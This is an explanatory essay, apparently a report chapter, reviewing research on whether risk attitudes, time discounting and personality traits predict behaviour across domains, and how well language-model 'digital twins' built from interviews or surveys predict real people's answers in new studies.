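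With the best multipliers, one personal value could explain all six choices for about 30% of employees, and the five insurance choices alone for 38%. These shares include people who always took the safest option, who count as consistent in the model whatever the multipliers. They made up 5% of the sample for all six choices and 26% for the five insurance choices, so most of the apparent consistency within insurance came from people who bought as much cover as they could. Someone who always buys full cover may be very cautious, and an agent could easily predict their next choice. But the agent could learn from those choices only a lower limit on the person's caution, not how they would weigh a risk against a higher price.

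When the researchers set every multiplier to 1, so that a person's aversion had to be equally strong in all six domains, no more than 8% of employees were consistent. Letting only the retirement portfolio's multiplier vary brought the share back to 28%. Within insurance, requiring equal strength lowered the share only from 38% to 31%.

### Equal strength, equal rank and the size of the stakes

The Alcoa figures are compatible with the 2011 result of Barseghyan and colleagues, who rejected the hypothesis that people are equally risk averse in car and home insurance. If everyone were more cautious about houses than cars by the same factor, that would produce this result without changing how people rank from most to least cautious.

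The two studies do not explain why the strength of risk aversion differs. Households might dislike losing money on their homes more than on their cars, or they might overestimate the chance of a burst pipe, which would appear as greater risk aversion in the 2011 study. The distinction matters for Ruth's agent if she later learns the true odds, because that should correct a mistaken belief but need not change her preferences.

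Ranks have limits too, since they did not hold between insurance choices with very different stakes in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018). Differences in wealth probably do not fully explain this, because the result seemed to hold after the researchers allowed for wealth and access to credit. Wealth could affect ranks because a household with savings can absorb a $1,000 loss that would ruin its neighbour, while neither could absorb a loss of $300,000. The two might then rank differently for small and large risks even if they felt the same about risk itself.

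The stakes of the Alcoa employees' choices were much closer in size. On average, the riskiest option in each kind of insurance saved between about $100 and $1,000 a year in premiums compared with the safest. This similarity may be one reason employees' ranks stayed fairly consistent across the kinds of insurance. But stakes can't fully explain how closely choices were related, because the retirement decision involved sums of a similar order and had almost no connection to the insurance choices.

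A person's attitude to risk can also depend on whether the choice involves gains or losses. Wiszniewski and Liberska asked 310 Polish adults to choose between a certain 3,000 zlotys and an 80% chance of 4,000, and between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. They repeated both questions with sums a hundred times larger. People more often took the safe option for gains and the risky option for losses, although in both cases the other option had the better average outcome. An agent that described someone as cautious after seeing them take only sure gains could easily mispredict their choice about a loss. The study is weak evidence about how people handle real money, because the sums were hypothetical and each situation had only one question, but it shows that even "cautious about money" may be too broad a description.

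### Self-reports, habits and gambles

Insurance and retirement accounts both concern only money. To compare attitudes across health, work and social life, researchers mostly rely on three kinds of measure. They ask people how willing they are to take risks, in general or in a particular domain. They record how often people do risky things, such as drinking or gambling. They also run behavioural tasks in which people choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon that may burst.

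Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 such measures from 579,114 people. They estimated how reliable each kind of measure is and how well different measures of the same kind agree. The last column of the table applies the earlier correction for noise by dividing the average correlation by the reliability. This is a rough calculation from averages and does not come from the meta-analysis.

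| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average correlation within the kind | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

On this calculation, results from behavioural tasks differ mainly because each task is so noisy. But nearly all the tasks involve money, so agreement among them is little evidence that the same attitude extends to health or friendship. Questions about stated willingness cover more domains, and the answers still agree fairly well, but the questions share a similar response format, which can itself make the answers agree.

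Agreement between different kinds of measure was much lower, at about 0.1 or less. Noise explains only part of this. If stated willingness has a reliability of 0.61 and a behavioural task has a reliability of 0.25, a perfect link between them would produce a correlation of 0.39, so an observed 0.1 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.26. Bagaïni and colleagues also tested noise more directly and found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures concerned the same domain accounted for 11.2% of that variation, more than any other characteristic of the measures or the people.

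An agent's records most resemble the second row because they count what a person did. Such counts depend on opportunity and habit as well as attitude. Bagaïni and colleagues note that owning a car gives someone more chances to drive dangerously, and that heavy drinking may reflect addiction. The reliability of frequency measures also varied widely, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Ruth's agent could establish quite firmly that she doesn't buy cigarettes, but the low correlations between counts in different domains suggest that it could infer little from this about how she handles other risks.

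### A general factor and how much it predicts

Despite these low correlations, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, found a general factor of risk preference across 39 measures, which they compared to general intelligence. Tisdall, MacNiven and colleagues (2024), in *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, describe the sample as 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin. The statistical model, called a bifactor model, treats each score as a sum:

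score = (loading × *R*) + (loading × specific factor) + noise.

The general factor, *R*, plays the same part as *g* in the shared-component model. Seven specific factors, unrelated to *R*, cover health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and choices between lotteries. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that *R* captured 61% of the variance that the model explained, not 61% of all the differences between people. *R* was also stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores six months apart, whereas the correlations for many of the behavioural tasks were below 0.5.

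A stable general factor can be consistent with weak correlations between individual measures, because combining many such measures can produce a dependable score. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports that the average correlations between Frey and colleagues' measures were 0.08 to 0.20 within each kind and 0.03 to 0.13 between kinds. By the earlier formula for combining measures, 39 measures with an average correlation of 0.1 would give a total with a reliability of 0.81.

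A dependable total can still predict any one new choice poorly. If *n* measures all have a correlation of ρ with each other and with a new one, their total has a correlation with the new one of

ρ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 39 measures and a ρ of 0.1, the correlation between their total and a new measure is 0.29, so the total explains about 8% of the variance in the new measure. One measure alone would explain 1%, and infinitely many would explain only 10%. An agent would therefore predict Ruth's decisions better if it observed her in many domains instead of one, but it could estimate her general attitude almost perfectly and still often be wrong about a particular decision.

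The general factor also depends on which measures go into it. Ralph Hertwig, who co-wrote the study, said in a press release from the research news service idw that the factor rested on self-reports and the frequency of risky activities. He said it seemed clear that behavioural tasks "don't assess risk preference across situations".

Reeck and colleagues tested whether a general attitude, estimated from DOSPERT answers, could predict behaviour in such a task. Their 304 participants made 120 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $16, and were paid the outcome of one choice. This gamble is worth $8 on average, 60% more than the sure payment. A person who would accept any gamble better than this one and refuse any worse has a risk premium of 60%.

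People with a greater general willingness to take risks demanded lower premiums (standardized coefficient −0.168). The coefficient for their attitude to investing was −0.124, just short of statistical significance. Reeck and colleagues conclude that general willingness to take risks predicts financial risk-taking better than attitude to investing does. But the two coefficients are close, and general willingness would explain only about 3% of the variance if it were the only predictor. The researchers also revised their model of the questionnaire after it fitted the data poorly, so the order might differ in another sample. They acknowledge that a survey study by Thomas Dohmen and others found the opposite, that questions about a specific domain predicted behaviour there better than a general question did.

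In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) tried to predict how often 760 people, mostly in Sweden, took 19 everyday risks, including smoking, gambling, breaking traffic rules, missing deadlines and telling a friend's secret. The researchers measured general risk preference, attraction to risk in six domains and nine other characteristics, and compared all 65,536 combinations of these 16 predictors.

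Impulsivity, the tendency to act without forethought, was the strongest predictor, with a standardized coefficient of 0.338. Next were sensation seeking, a taste for new and intense experiences (0.200), attraction to health risks (0.185), attraction to social risks (0.111) and being a man (0.087). General risk preference added nothing useful to these predictors. When the researchers divided the behaviours into five groups, it was not a likely predictor of any group, while attraction to health risks and attraction to social risks each mostly predicted behaviour in its own domain.

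This result still leaves room for transfer, because general risk preference did predict the frequency of risky behaviour on its own. It became redundant only once the model included impulsivity and sensation seeking, which each also predicted several kinds of behaviour. Impulsivity predicted procrastination as well as risks to health, safety and money. The best predictor of everyday risk-taking across domains may therefore be something other than an attitude to risk. The evidence is limited because participants came through friends, Facebook groups and posters, two-thirds were women, and all the data were self-reported. Many of the 19 behaviours are also things people do on impulse. Ruth will probably have weeks to think about her knee, so impulsivity might matter less there than for speeding.

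### Money later and health later

Impulsivity is related to a second disposition, how much a person values a reward less because it comes later. Psychologists often describe this as

V = A / (1 + kD),

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *V* is what the reward is worth now. A larger *k* means steeper discounting. If Ruth is indifferent between $100 today and $150 in a year, her *k* is 0.5 per year. If the same *k* applied to health, she would be indifferent between 10 weeks free of pain now and 15 weeks free of pain a year from now.

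In the 1990s, the psychologist Gretchen Chapman asked people to choose between sooner and later money, and between sooner and later periods of good health. She found only weak correlations between their discount rates for money and for health. A 2020 review by Amy Odum and others found more support for a general disposition, concluding that people who discount money steeply tend to discount other things steeply too, although most people discount food, drugs and health more steeply than money. As with insurance, how people rank relative to one another partly carries over between domains.

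Einav and colleagues, who studied risk, cite a similar 2008 study of discount rates by Christopher Chabris and others. It found that discount rates for money, measured in a laboratory, predicted everyday behaviour such as exercise and smoking, though they predicted any single behaviour only weakly.

One reason to expect only a weak link between patience with money and patience with health is that people can borrow and save money but not health. Suppose Ruth can choose between $100 today and $150 in a year, and can borrow at 10% a year. However impatient she is, she would do better to borrow $100 today, wait for the $150 and keep the $40 left after repaying the loan. Someone who takes the $100 instead may be unable to borrow, may doubt that the later payment will arrive or may not have thought of borrowing. We can infer little from any of these reasons about how that person values their health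 next year.

It is also unclear which treatment an impatient person would prefer. Surgery means immediate pain and time off work, in return for a knee that may be better in several months. Physiotherapy avoids the operation but requires effort every week before it brings much relief. Ruth might choose either one to get the unpleasant part over with, or to put it off.

Ruth's shopping records include choices about delay, but mostly delays of a few days and small sums. She pays $4 to receive a parcel one day sooner. If getting the parcel today is worth $40 to her, getting it tomorrow is worth $36, which implies a *k* of about 0.11 per day, or 41 per year. An agent that applied this figure unchanged to her health would conclude that she would trade eight years without pain, starting a year from now, for 10 weeks without pain starting today. The agent could sensibly use the $4 only to compare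 Ruth with other shoppers, and it would then need evidence that people who pay for fast delivery also make different health choices from people who don't.

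## Whether people act consistently across situations

The weekend invitation involves little money and no danger, so Ruth's attitudes to risk and delay are little help in deciding how to answer it. Her agent might instead conclude from her calendar that she is reserved, or loyal to her friends, and reply accordingly. Psychologists call such tendencies traits and have argued since the 1920s about how well a trait predicts what a person does from one situation to the next.

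### Honest children and talkative boys

Early researchers assumed that people would rank the same on a trait across situations, so a child who was more honest than another would behave more honestly in every situation that tested honesty. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne, Mark May and colleagues reported tests in which schoolchildren had opportunities to cheat, lie or steal. According to *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, knowing whether a child cheated on a test was of almost no use in predicting whether the same child would steal money.

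Theodore Newcomb found much the same for extraversion. In the 1920s, he studied 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, collecting daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at table and how much of the time he played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, which shocked Newcomb, according to *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004).

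*Personality and Assessment* (Mischel, 1968) reviewed decades of such findings and coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for a correlation of 0.20 to 0.30. According to the passage quoted in *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009), this was the typical correlation between a trait score from a questionnaire and responses measured in some other way, though people often cite it as a limit on how consistently anyone behaves. An agent that relies on Ruth's description of herself is making this kind of prediction. An agent that predicts one kind of behaviour from another is doing something closer to what Newcomb studied, and the correlations in that study were no higher. Psychologists usually cite Mischel's book for correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between single acts.

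Funder reports that Richard Nisbett later raised the limit to 0.40, and that correlations in this range give correct yes-or-no predictions 65% to 70% of the time. Those percentages come from the formula (1 + r)/2, which applies when the predictor and the outcome each divide people into two equal groups. For two bell curves split at the median, the earlier formula gives 60% to 63%. Either way, an agent would be wrong about three or four times in ten. Funder adds that some of the best-known experiments on the power of situations found effects no larger than this, so a low correlation for traits does not show that situations explain everything else.

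### Averages and single acts

Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad disposition. In 1979 he showed that a person's average behaviour over many occasions is very consistent, even though single acts are not. In *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, Larsen examined reports of feelings from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were seldom highly consistent between situations, but people's average levels tended to be.

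The earlier formulas for combining measures show how both findings can be true. Newcomb found an average correlation of 0.14 between situations. If every pair of situations correlated at that level, boys' average talkativeness in ten situations would correlate at 0.62 with their average in ten others, but at only 0.29 with how much they talk in one new situation.

| Situations averaged | Correlation with a second average of the same size | Correlation with one new act | Chance of placing the new act on the correct side of the median |
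|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 61% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.37 | 62% |

With records from fifty situations, an agent could predict quite well whether Ruth will be more sociable than most people over the next fifty, but it would still be wrong about this particular weekend almost 40% of the time. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) compare averages of this kind to a region's climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but someone deciding what to wear tomorrow needs a weather forecast. The same limit applies when a language model uses personality traits to generalize from one domain to another, which a later section covers.

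Some of the variation between situations that averaging treats as noise may be stable. Suppose, for illustration, that 14% of the variance in how people respond to invitations reflects a general tendency, 30% reflects stable habits specific to one kind of invitation, and 56% is chance. An agent with a long record of Ruth's responses to many different kinds of invitation would predict the next one with a correlation of √0.14, or 0.37. With an equally long record of the right kind of invitation, the correlation would be √(0.14 + 0.30), or 0.66. With a long record of a single wrong kind, it would be only 0.14/0.66, or 0.21. The agent therefore benefits from knowing which of Ruth's past invitations resemble this one, if such habits exist.

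### Stable patterns at a summer camp

Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such patterns at another summer camp, a residential programme for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems. Observers followed the children over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. Mischel and Shoda describe the study in detail.

Earlier studies had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. The camp researchers instead asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular children. The answers often contained conditions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features of these conditions that stood out were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers then chose five situations that observers could record: another child teasing or threatening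 the child, another child making a friendly approach, an adult praising the child, an adult warning the child, and an adult punishing the child with time out from the group.

For each situation, the researchers converted a child's frequency of verbal aggression into standard deviations above or below the average for all the children. This adjusted for the fact that children are more aggressive when others tease them than when adults praise them. The researchers calculated each child's profile of five scores twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two versions. If children differed only in their general aggressiveness, the variation within a profile would be noise, and the average correlation would be zero.

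Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the other children, after a friendly approach. The correlation between each child's two profiles was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. The table gives the averages for all the children and the results of repeating the test with only the three unpleasant situations.

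| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | Not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The averages for five situations were all statistically significant, although the one for friendly or helpful talk was low. For the three unpleasant situations, the averages for whining and friendly talk were not significant. Mischel and Shoda call the stable part of a profile an "if ... then ..." pattern, such as "if an adult warns this child, then the child shouts." The evidence for such patterns is good for aggression and compliance, but it comes from children in a treatment programme over one summer, and a profile of three or five scores is a crude measure of a person.

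The patterns may also explain why people consider themselves consistent when tests of their behaviour suggest otherwise. Mischel and Philip Peake had observed 63 students at Carleton College in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library, recording behaviour that other students had identified as conscientious. Students who described themselves as consistent were no more consistent from one kind of situation to another than the others. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data, the profiles of the self-described consistent students had an average stability near 0.5, while the others' profiles had almost none. If Ruth tells her agent that she is reliable, she may mean only that she never misses a deadline at work and always answers her sister.

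To explain the patterns, Mischel and Shoda propose that features of a situation activate a person's interpretations, expectations, feelings and goals, which activate one another and eventually produce behaviour. In one of their examples, a patient waiting for test results sees a threat to their health, believes nothing can be done about it, and becomes more anxious and more alert to signs of danger. The connections between these thoughts and feelings stay the same across situations, but different situations activate different thoughts and feelings.

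Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 such people in 15 situations. The simulated people had stable profiles, with an average correlation of 0.66, though this figure depends on how much randomness the programmers include. They also differed in their average behaviour across situations, even though the program contained no general disposition. A domain-general component, like the general factor of risk preference in the previous section, can therefore appear in data without a single underlying attitude causing it. Such a component could still improve predictions, but an agent could not assume that it would hold in situations unlike those in the data.

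### Whether the weekend is a pleasure, a duty or a cost

Mischel concludes that there is no theoretical reason to expect a person to behave similarly in two situations unless the situations have an equivalent meaning for that person. On this view, two domains are similar for Ruth if she interprets them similarly, however a developer labels them. To her, a weekend with friends might have more in common with a hospital visit than with a party.

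Suppose Ruth accepts 40% of the invitations in her calendar, fewer than most people do. An agent that stored only this average would probably decline an invitation for the weekend. But with the same calendar, Ruth might accept or decline, depending on what the weekend means to her.

| What the weekend is to Ruth | Past events that resemble it for her | Her likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| A pleasure, because she rarely sees this friend | Concerts and long lunches that she arranged herself | Yes |
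| A duty, because the friend is getting divorced and needs company | Driving a neighbour to hospital, a cousin's christening | Yes, even if she would rather stay at home |
| A cost, because she must talk to strangers for two days | Office parties that she left early | No, or only for an afternoon |

A user model could represent this as

P(yes) = Σ_k P(k) × P(yes | k),

where *k* stands for the possible interpretations. If the agent gives pleasure a probability of 0.2, duty 0.5 and cost 0.3, and expects Ruth to accept in 90%, 80% and 10% of such cases, then

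P(yes) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.61.

This forecast is too uncertain for the agent to answer on Ruth's behalf. But if the agent asks whether she feels she ought to go and she says yes, the forecast rises to 80%. If she says she is dreading the strangers and feels no obligation, it falls to 10%. Real motives overlap more than this, since a weekend can be both a duty and a pleasure, but the example shows how the two parts of the forecast differ. Records from other areas of life can help estimate P(yes | k), because Ruth may keep promises to colleagues and neighbours for the same reason she keeps them to friends. They help less with P(k), which depends on what she thinks of this friend and this weekend.

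An agent that infers a person's interpretation of a situation from behaviour alone faces the same problem as it did with Daniel's groceries. Ruth may have attended the christening out of duty or for pleasure, so an agent that files it under duty is making an assumption. A language model can use its guess about how most people would see a christening as a baseline, but Ruth may see it differently.

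Funder raises a different objection, about how finely to divide situations. He imagines Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home. Even at home, she lets her husband decide what they have for dinner but not how they spend money. Each narrower description predicts better but explains less, until the claim is only that someone who dominates business meetings tends to dominate business meetings. Similarly, a user model with the entry "declines weekends away with more than five strangers" might be accurate, but it would contain no information about the user's knee.

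Mischel and Shoda's answer is to describe situations by the features that matter to the person, since these recur in many places. Someone sensitive to rejection, for example, may react badly to a partner's criticism or inattention wherever it occurs. Similarly, Ruth may buy refundable tickets because she hates commitments she cannot undo. The same feature could matter to her when she considers an operation, or a weekend in a remote house that she could not easily leave. Her agent would have to check with her whether she sees all three this way.

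### Following people through everyday life

In newer studies, people report on their situations several times a day. The main difficulty is separating the situations people encounter from how they interpret them. *Pathological Personality Traits and the Experience of Daily Situations* had independent raters judge situations that 180 students described, then removed the raters' shared view from each student's own rating. The remainder, the student's personal interpretation, accounted for most of the link between measures of troubled personality and what the students experienced.

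Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, combined two studies. In the first, 186 students joined six weekly online discussions that followed a standard format, so differences in their ratings mostly reflected how they interpreted the discussions. In the second, 1,596 adults aged about 18 to 40 sent in 72,211 reports from their everyday lives. At each prompt, they rated their current state, such as how shy or sociable they were, and their view of the situation, such as whether work needed to be done. They also recorded who they were with, where they were and what they were doing.

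The links between how people saw a situation and how they were in it were mostly weak, but their strengths were similar in the two studies, correlating at 0.89 across 40 pairs of ratings. Bauditz and colleagues infer that the links come mainly from how people interpret a situation, since the links persisted when everyone faced much the same one.

Circumstances still mattered. In 158 of 450 comparisons between circumstances, a link differed by a statistically significant amount, and some links changed direction. At work, people tended to be more outgoing than usual when they saw more duty in a situation than they usually did. When they were socializing, seeing more duty went with being less outgoing. Bauditz and colleagues suggest that a duty to get something done conflicts with the aim of enjoying other people's company. So if Ruth sees the weekend as a duty, her energy in meetings may be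 a poor guide to how she would behave that weekend.

Only 11% of the variation in how much duty people saw in a situation came from stable differences between people. An agent would therefore gain little from recording that Ruth is dutiful in general, and would need to know how she sees a particular event. Her calendar may help by showing who will be there and where, since who people were with changed the links more than place or activity did. But the study did not test whether any of this predicts a later choice. People also rated themselves and their situations at the same moment, so a bad mood could have affected both ratings. Bauditz and colleagues cite earlier work in which several such links weakened or vanished after researchers accounted for mood.

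Psychologists no longer dispute that traits exist, and Funder considers that argument settled decades ago. Mischel accepts that people have stable average levels of behaviour, as well as stable patterns of variation around those averages. Psychologists still disagree about how much the patterns add to the averages. Funder cites a 2008 analysis by Marc Fournier and others in which people's average levels had a stability of about 0.80 and their patterns only about 0.30. He notes that patterns are harder to measure, because they are what remains after subtracting the averages, and he asks whether they predict anything important in people's lives, as traits do.

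People may differ in how consistently they act across situations. McKenna, Caldwell and Cervone (2019), in *Predicting Personality Coherence across Personality Trait Categories*, grouped circumstances separately for each participant, using that person's beliefs about themselves and their situations, and found that people reported consistent behaviour within each of their groups of circumstances. *Idiographic Traits* reports that individual patterns of personality stay consistent over time for some people but not all. Larsen found that people who were more consistent across one pair of situations tended to be more consistent across others. Ruth's agent could therefore test how well her behaviour with colleagues predicts her behaviour with her family. If the prediction is poor, it could rely less on her past behaviour when answering her friend.

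## Whether language models of real people predict them in new domains

Earlier methods needed data on other people to show how a trait or taste in one domain relates to choices in another. A digital twin doesn't need these data, because its language model connects the two domains using whatever it learned about people in training. In this way, Ruth's agent could produce answers about her deductible, her knee and the weekend in seconds.

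### From an interview to a twin

To make most twins, the developer puts the person's record into a prompt, adds the new question, and instructs the model to answer as that person would, without training a model for each person. To get such records, Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, a large interview study, which begins by asking people to tell their life story and later covers subjects such as race and arrests. It added about 82 follow-up questions per person, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire and the economic games.

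*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead used questionnaires, asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions. Fourteen questions covered demographics, 279 personality, 85 cognitive ability, and 34 economic preferences such as attitudes to risk and delay. The other 88 came from well-known experiments on judgment and a study of prices. The researchers left these 88 out of the twins' prompts and used them as the test. Participants answered the 88 again in a fourth session so that the researchers could measure how consistent people's own answers were.

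*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as lossy by design, since no set of answers fully captures a person. Much of each interview transcript also seems redundant. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the twins matched 67.1% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, compared with 69.4% for the full transcript. With bullet-point summaries of the interviews instead, they matched 68.7%, so how people talked added little to the facts they mentioned.

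### The early results and what they left out

In the 2024 first version of their study, Park and colleagues reported that twins built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives a figure of about 70% on the same scale for twins built only from demographics, and so estimates that the interview adds roughly 15 points. In Toubia and colleagues' test, twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of the 81.7% accuracy people achieved when retested. Random answers were 59.2% accurate.

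Neither result established that twins could predict people in new domains. Toubia and colleagues compared their twins only with random answers, so a model given only demographics might have done just as well. Peng and colleagues point out that the 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If someone tells the interviewer that she is too ill to work, her twin can report that she has no job without predicting anything. Both studies also used well-known surveys and experiments, whose results may have been in the language models' training data.

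Park and colleagues have since revised their study, using Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. They checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview. For 200 participants, they also used a language model to label whether each remaining answer was stated or implied in the interview transcript. About 10% of the answers were stated, and 41% were either stated or implied. The share stated or implied was 70% for questions about facts and behaviour, but about a quarter for questions about political, social and moral attitudes. When an answer was neither stated nor clearly implied, interview twins were still about 5 points more accurate than twins given only demographics. This difference is better evidence of transfer than the overall score, although the labelling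 model may have missed subtler hints.

The revised study also compared twins built from different kinds of record. The table shows the percentage of survey answers each kind of twin matched, its average error on five personality traits (on a scale of 1 to 5) and its average error in the economic games (on a scale of 0 to 1).

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Personality error | Error in games |
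|---|---|---|---|
| Most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The three columns test different things. For the survey, the researchers removed only the question they were predicting, so a twin asked whether sex before marriage is wrong could still use the person's answer to the same question about teenagers. Much of the gain on the survey is therefore prediction within a domain. The personality test was stricter because the researchers removed every question about the trait they were predicting, but the most detailed twins still closed about half of the gap between predicting the average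 answer and matching people's own consistency.

In the games, where people played for real money, the extra information did not improve predictions at all. Predictions from people's own earlier choices had a much lower error, so better predictions were possible. But no one said in their interview how they would play, and the labelling model found grounds to infer it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express without showing how those values affect choices when money or reputation is at stake. An agent that interviewed Ruth about her life would have the same difficulty predicting her choices when she had money or reputation to lose.

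The paragraphs that people wrote about themselves were no better than demographics. They resemble the short written profile that an agent might keep.

However, the language model made good use of the longer records. Park and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on other participants' answers to each target question, along with their demographics and other survey answers. It matched 72.6% of answers, while the best twins matched 72.8% without access to other participants' answers, although they also had the interviews. For attitudes of this kind, a language model's general knowledge can apparently replace much of the data on how answers relate to each other. Park and two of his colleagues have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

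### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng and colleagues published a more demanding test in *Science Advances* in 2026. They invited the people in Toubia and colleagues' dataset to take part in 19 new studies and gave each person's twin the same questions. In all, 1,784 people took part, many in several studies. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes on subjects including creativity, politics, privacy, fairness, luxury goods, news and job preferences. The outcomes included how willing people were to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Some questions came from published research, but many were new and so could not have been in the language model's training data.

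Each twin was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, given one person's answers to all 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The table compares the twins with the same model given less information, by accuracy and by correlation across people.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
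| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from the language model's general knowledge. Adding demographics and then the other 486 answers raised it by only 0.014 in total, and the increase from adding the answers, from 0.746 to 0.748, was not statistically significant. For comparison, people's retest accuracy on Toubia and colleagues' original tasks, which used different questions, was 0.817.

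The full record did improve the correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and significantly so for 97. But the average, 0.197, is low. By the earlier formula, a prediction with that correlation puts a person on the correct side of the median about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% for demographics alone. Noise in people's answers explains only a little of the shortfall. Correcting for it would raise the average to about 0.25 if the new questions were about as reliable as those Ahn and colleagues analysed, which had a retest correlation of 0.612.

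Other language models did not do much better. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained further on the original dataset. Their highest correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off. A summary of the person about a tenth as long as the full record worked almost as well as the record itself.

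To find out whether the language model or the data was responsible, they trained a separate conventional machine-learning model for each of 106 outcomes. Each model learned from the 500 answers of up to 650 participants and their answers to the new question, then predicted the other participants' answers to that question. Even with 650 participants, the average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation matched that of a conventional model trained on about 180 people, but their accuracy matched that of one trained on only about 75.

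This result limits what better language models could achieve with the same records. The conventional model had data on people in both domains, which earlier sections described as necessary, and it still predicted individuals poorly. Some of the error may come from training on only 650 people, which is few for learning how hundreds of answers relate to a new one. But the 500 questions include many of the standard scales that psychologists and economists have developed over decades, and Peng and colleagues conclude that even these give limited information about how a person will answer a new question.

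### Which questions and which people

The twins correlated more strongly with their people on questions about cognitive skills and about people's dealings with technology. Correlations were also relatively high for social questions, such as those about conflict or helping others, but lower where people might want to give a socially acceptable answer. Ruth's invitation is a social question that also has a socially acceptable answer, since a polite guest says she would love to come. Peng and colleagues saw signs that twins give such answers more readily than people do.

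Correlations were lower for political questions and questions about whether something is good or bad. They were higher when people answered on a scale. A scale records finer differences than a yes-or-no question, but it also lets a twin copy a person's habit of choosing high or middle numbers. Copying that habit would raise the correlation even if the twin couldn't predict what the person thinks about the new subject.

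Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias and suggest that the language model's training data may cover some groups better. People with moderate views may also choose answers near the middle of a scale more often. Those answers are easier to predict when accuracy is measured by distance, which could explain part of the difference.

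Park and colleagues found that richer records can narrow these gaps. With demographics alone, their twins' survey accuracy was 6.9 points higher for the best-predicted education group than for the worst. With interviews and survey answers, the difference fell to 2.7 points, less than the difference in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. But the gap between people who attended religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

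### Too average, too typical and too sensible

Representation bias is one of five distortions that Peng and colleagues describe. Another is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differ too little from one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were also closer to those of a language model with no information about the person than to the person's own (distances of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1).

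They found stereotyping through a similar comparison. The answers of full twins differed by only 0.132 from those of twins given only demographics. Most of what the language model added to its generic answer therefore seems to be a stereotype of someone of that age, income, religion and politics. Ruth's twin might mostly give the stereotypical answers of a 54-year-old woman with her income, despite everything else in its prompt.

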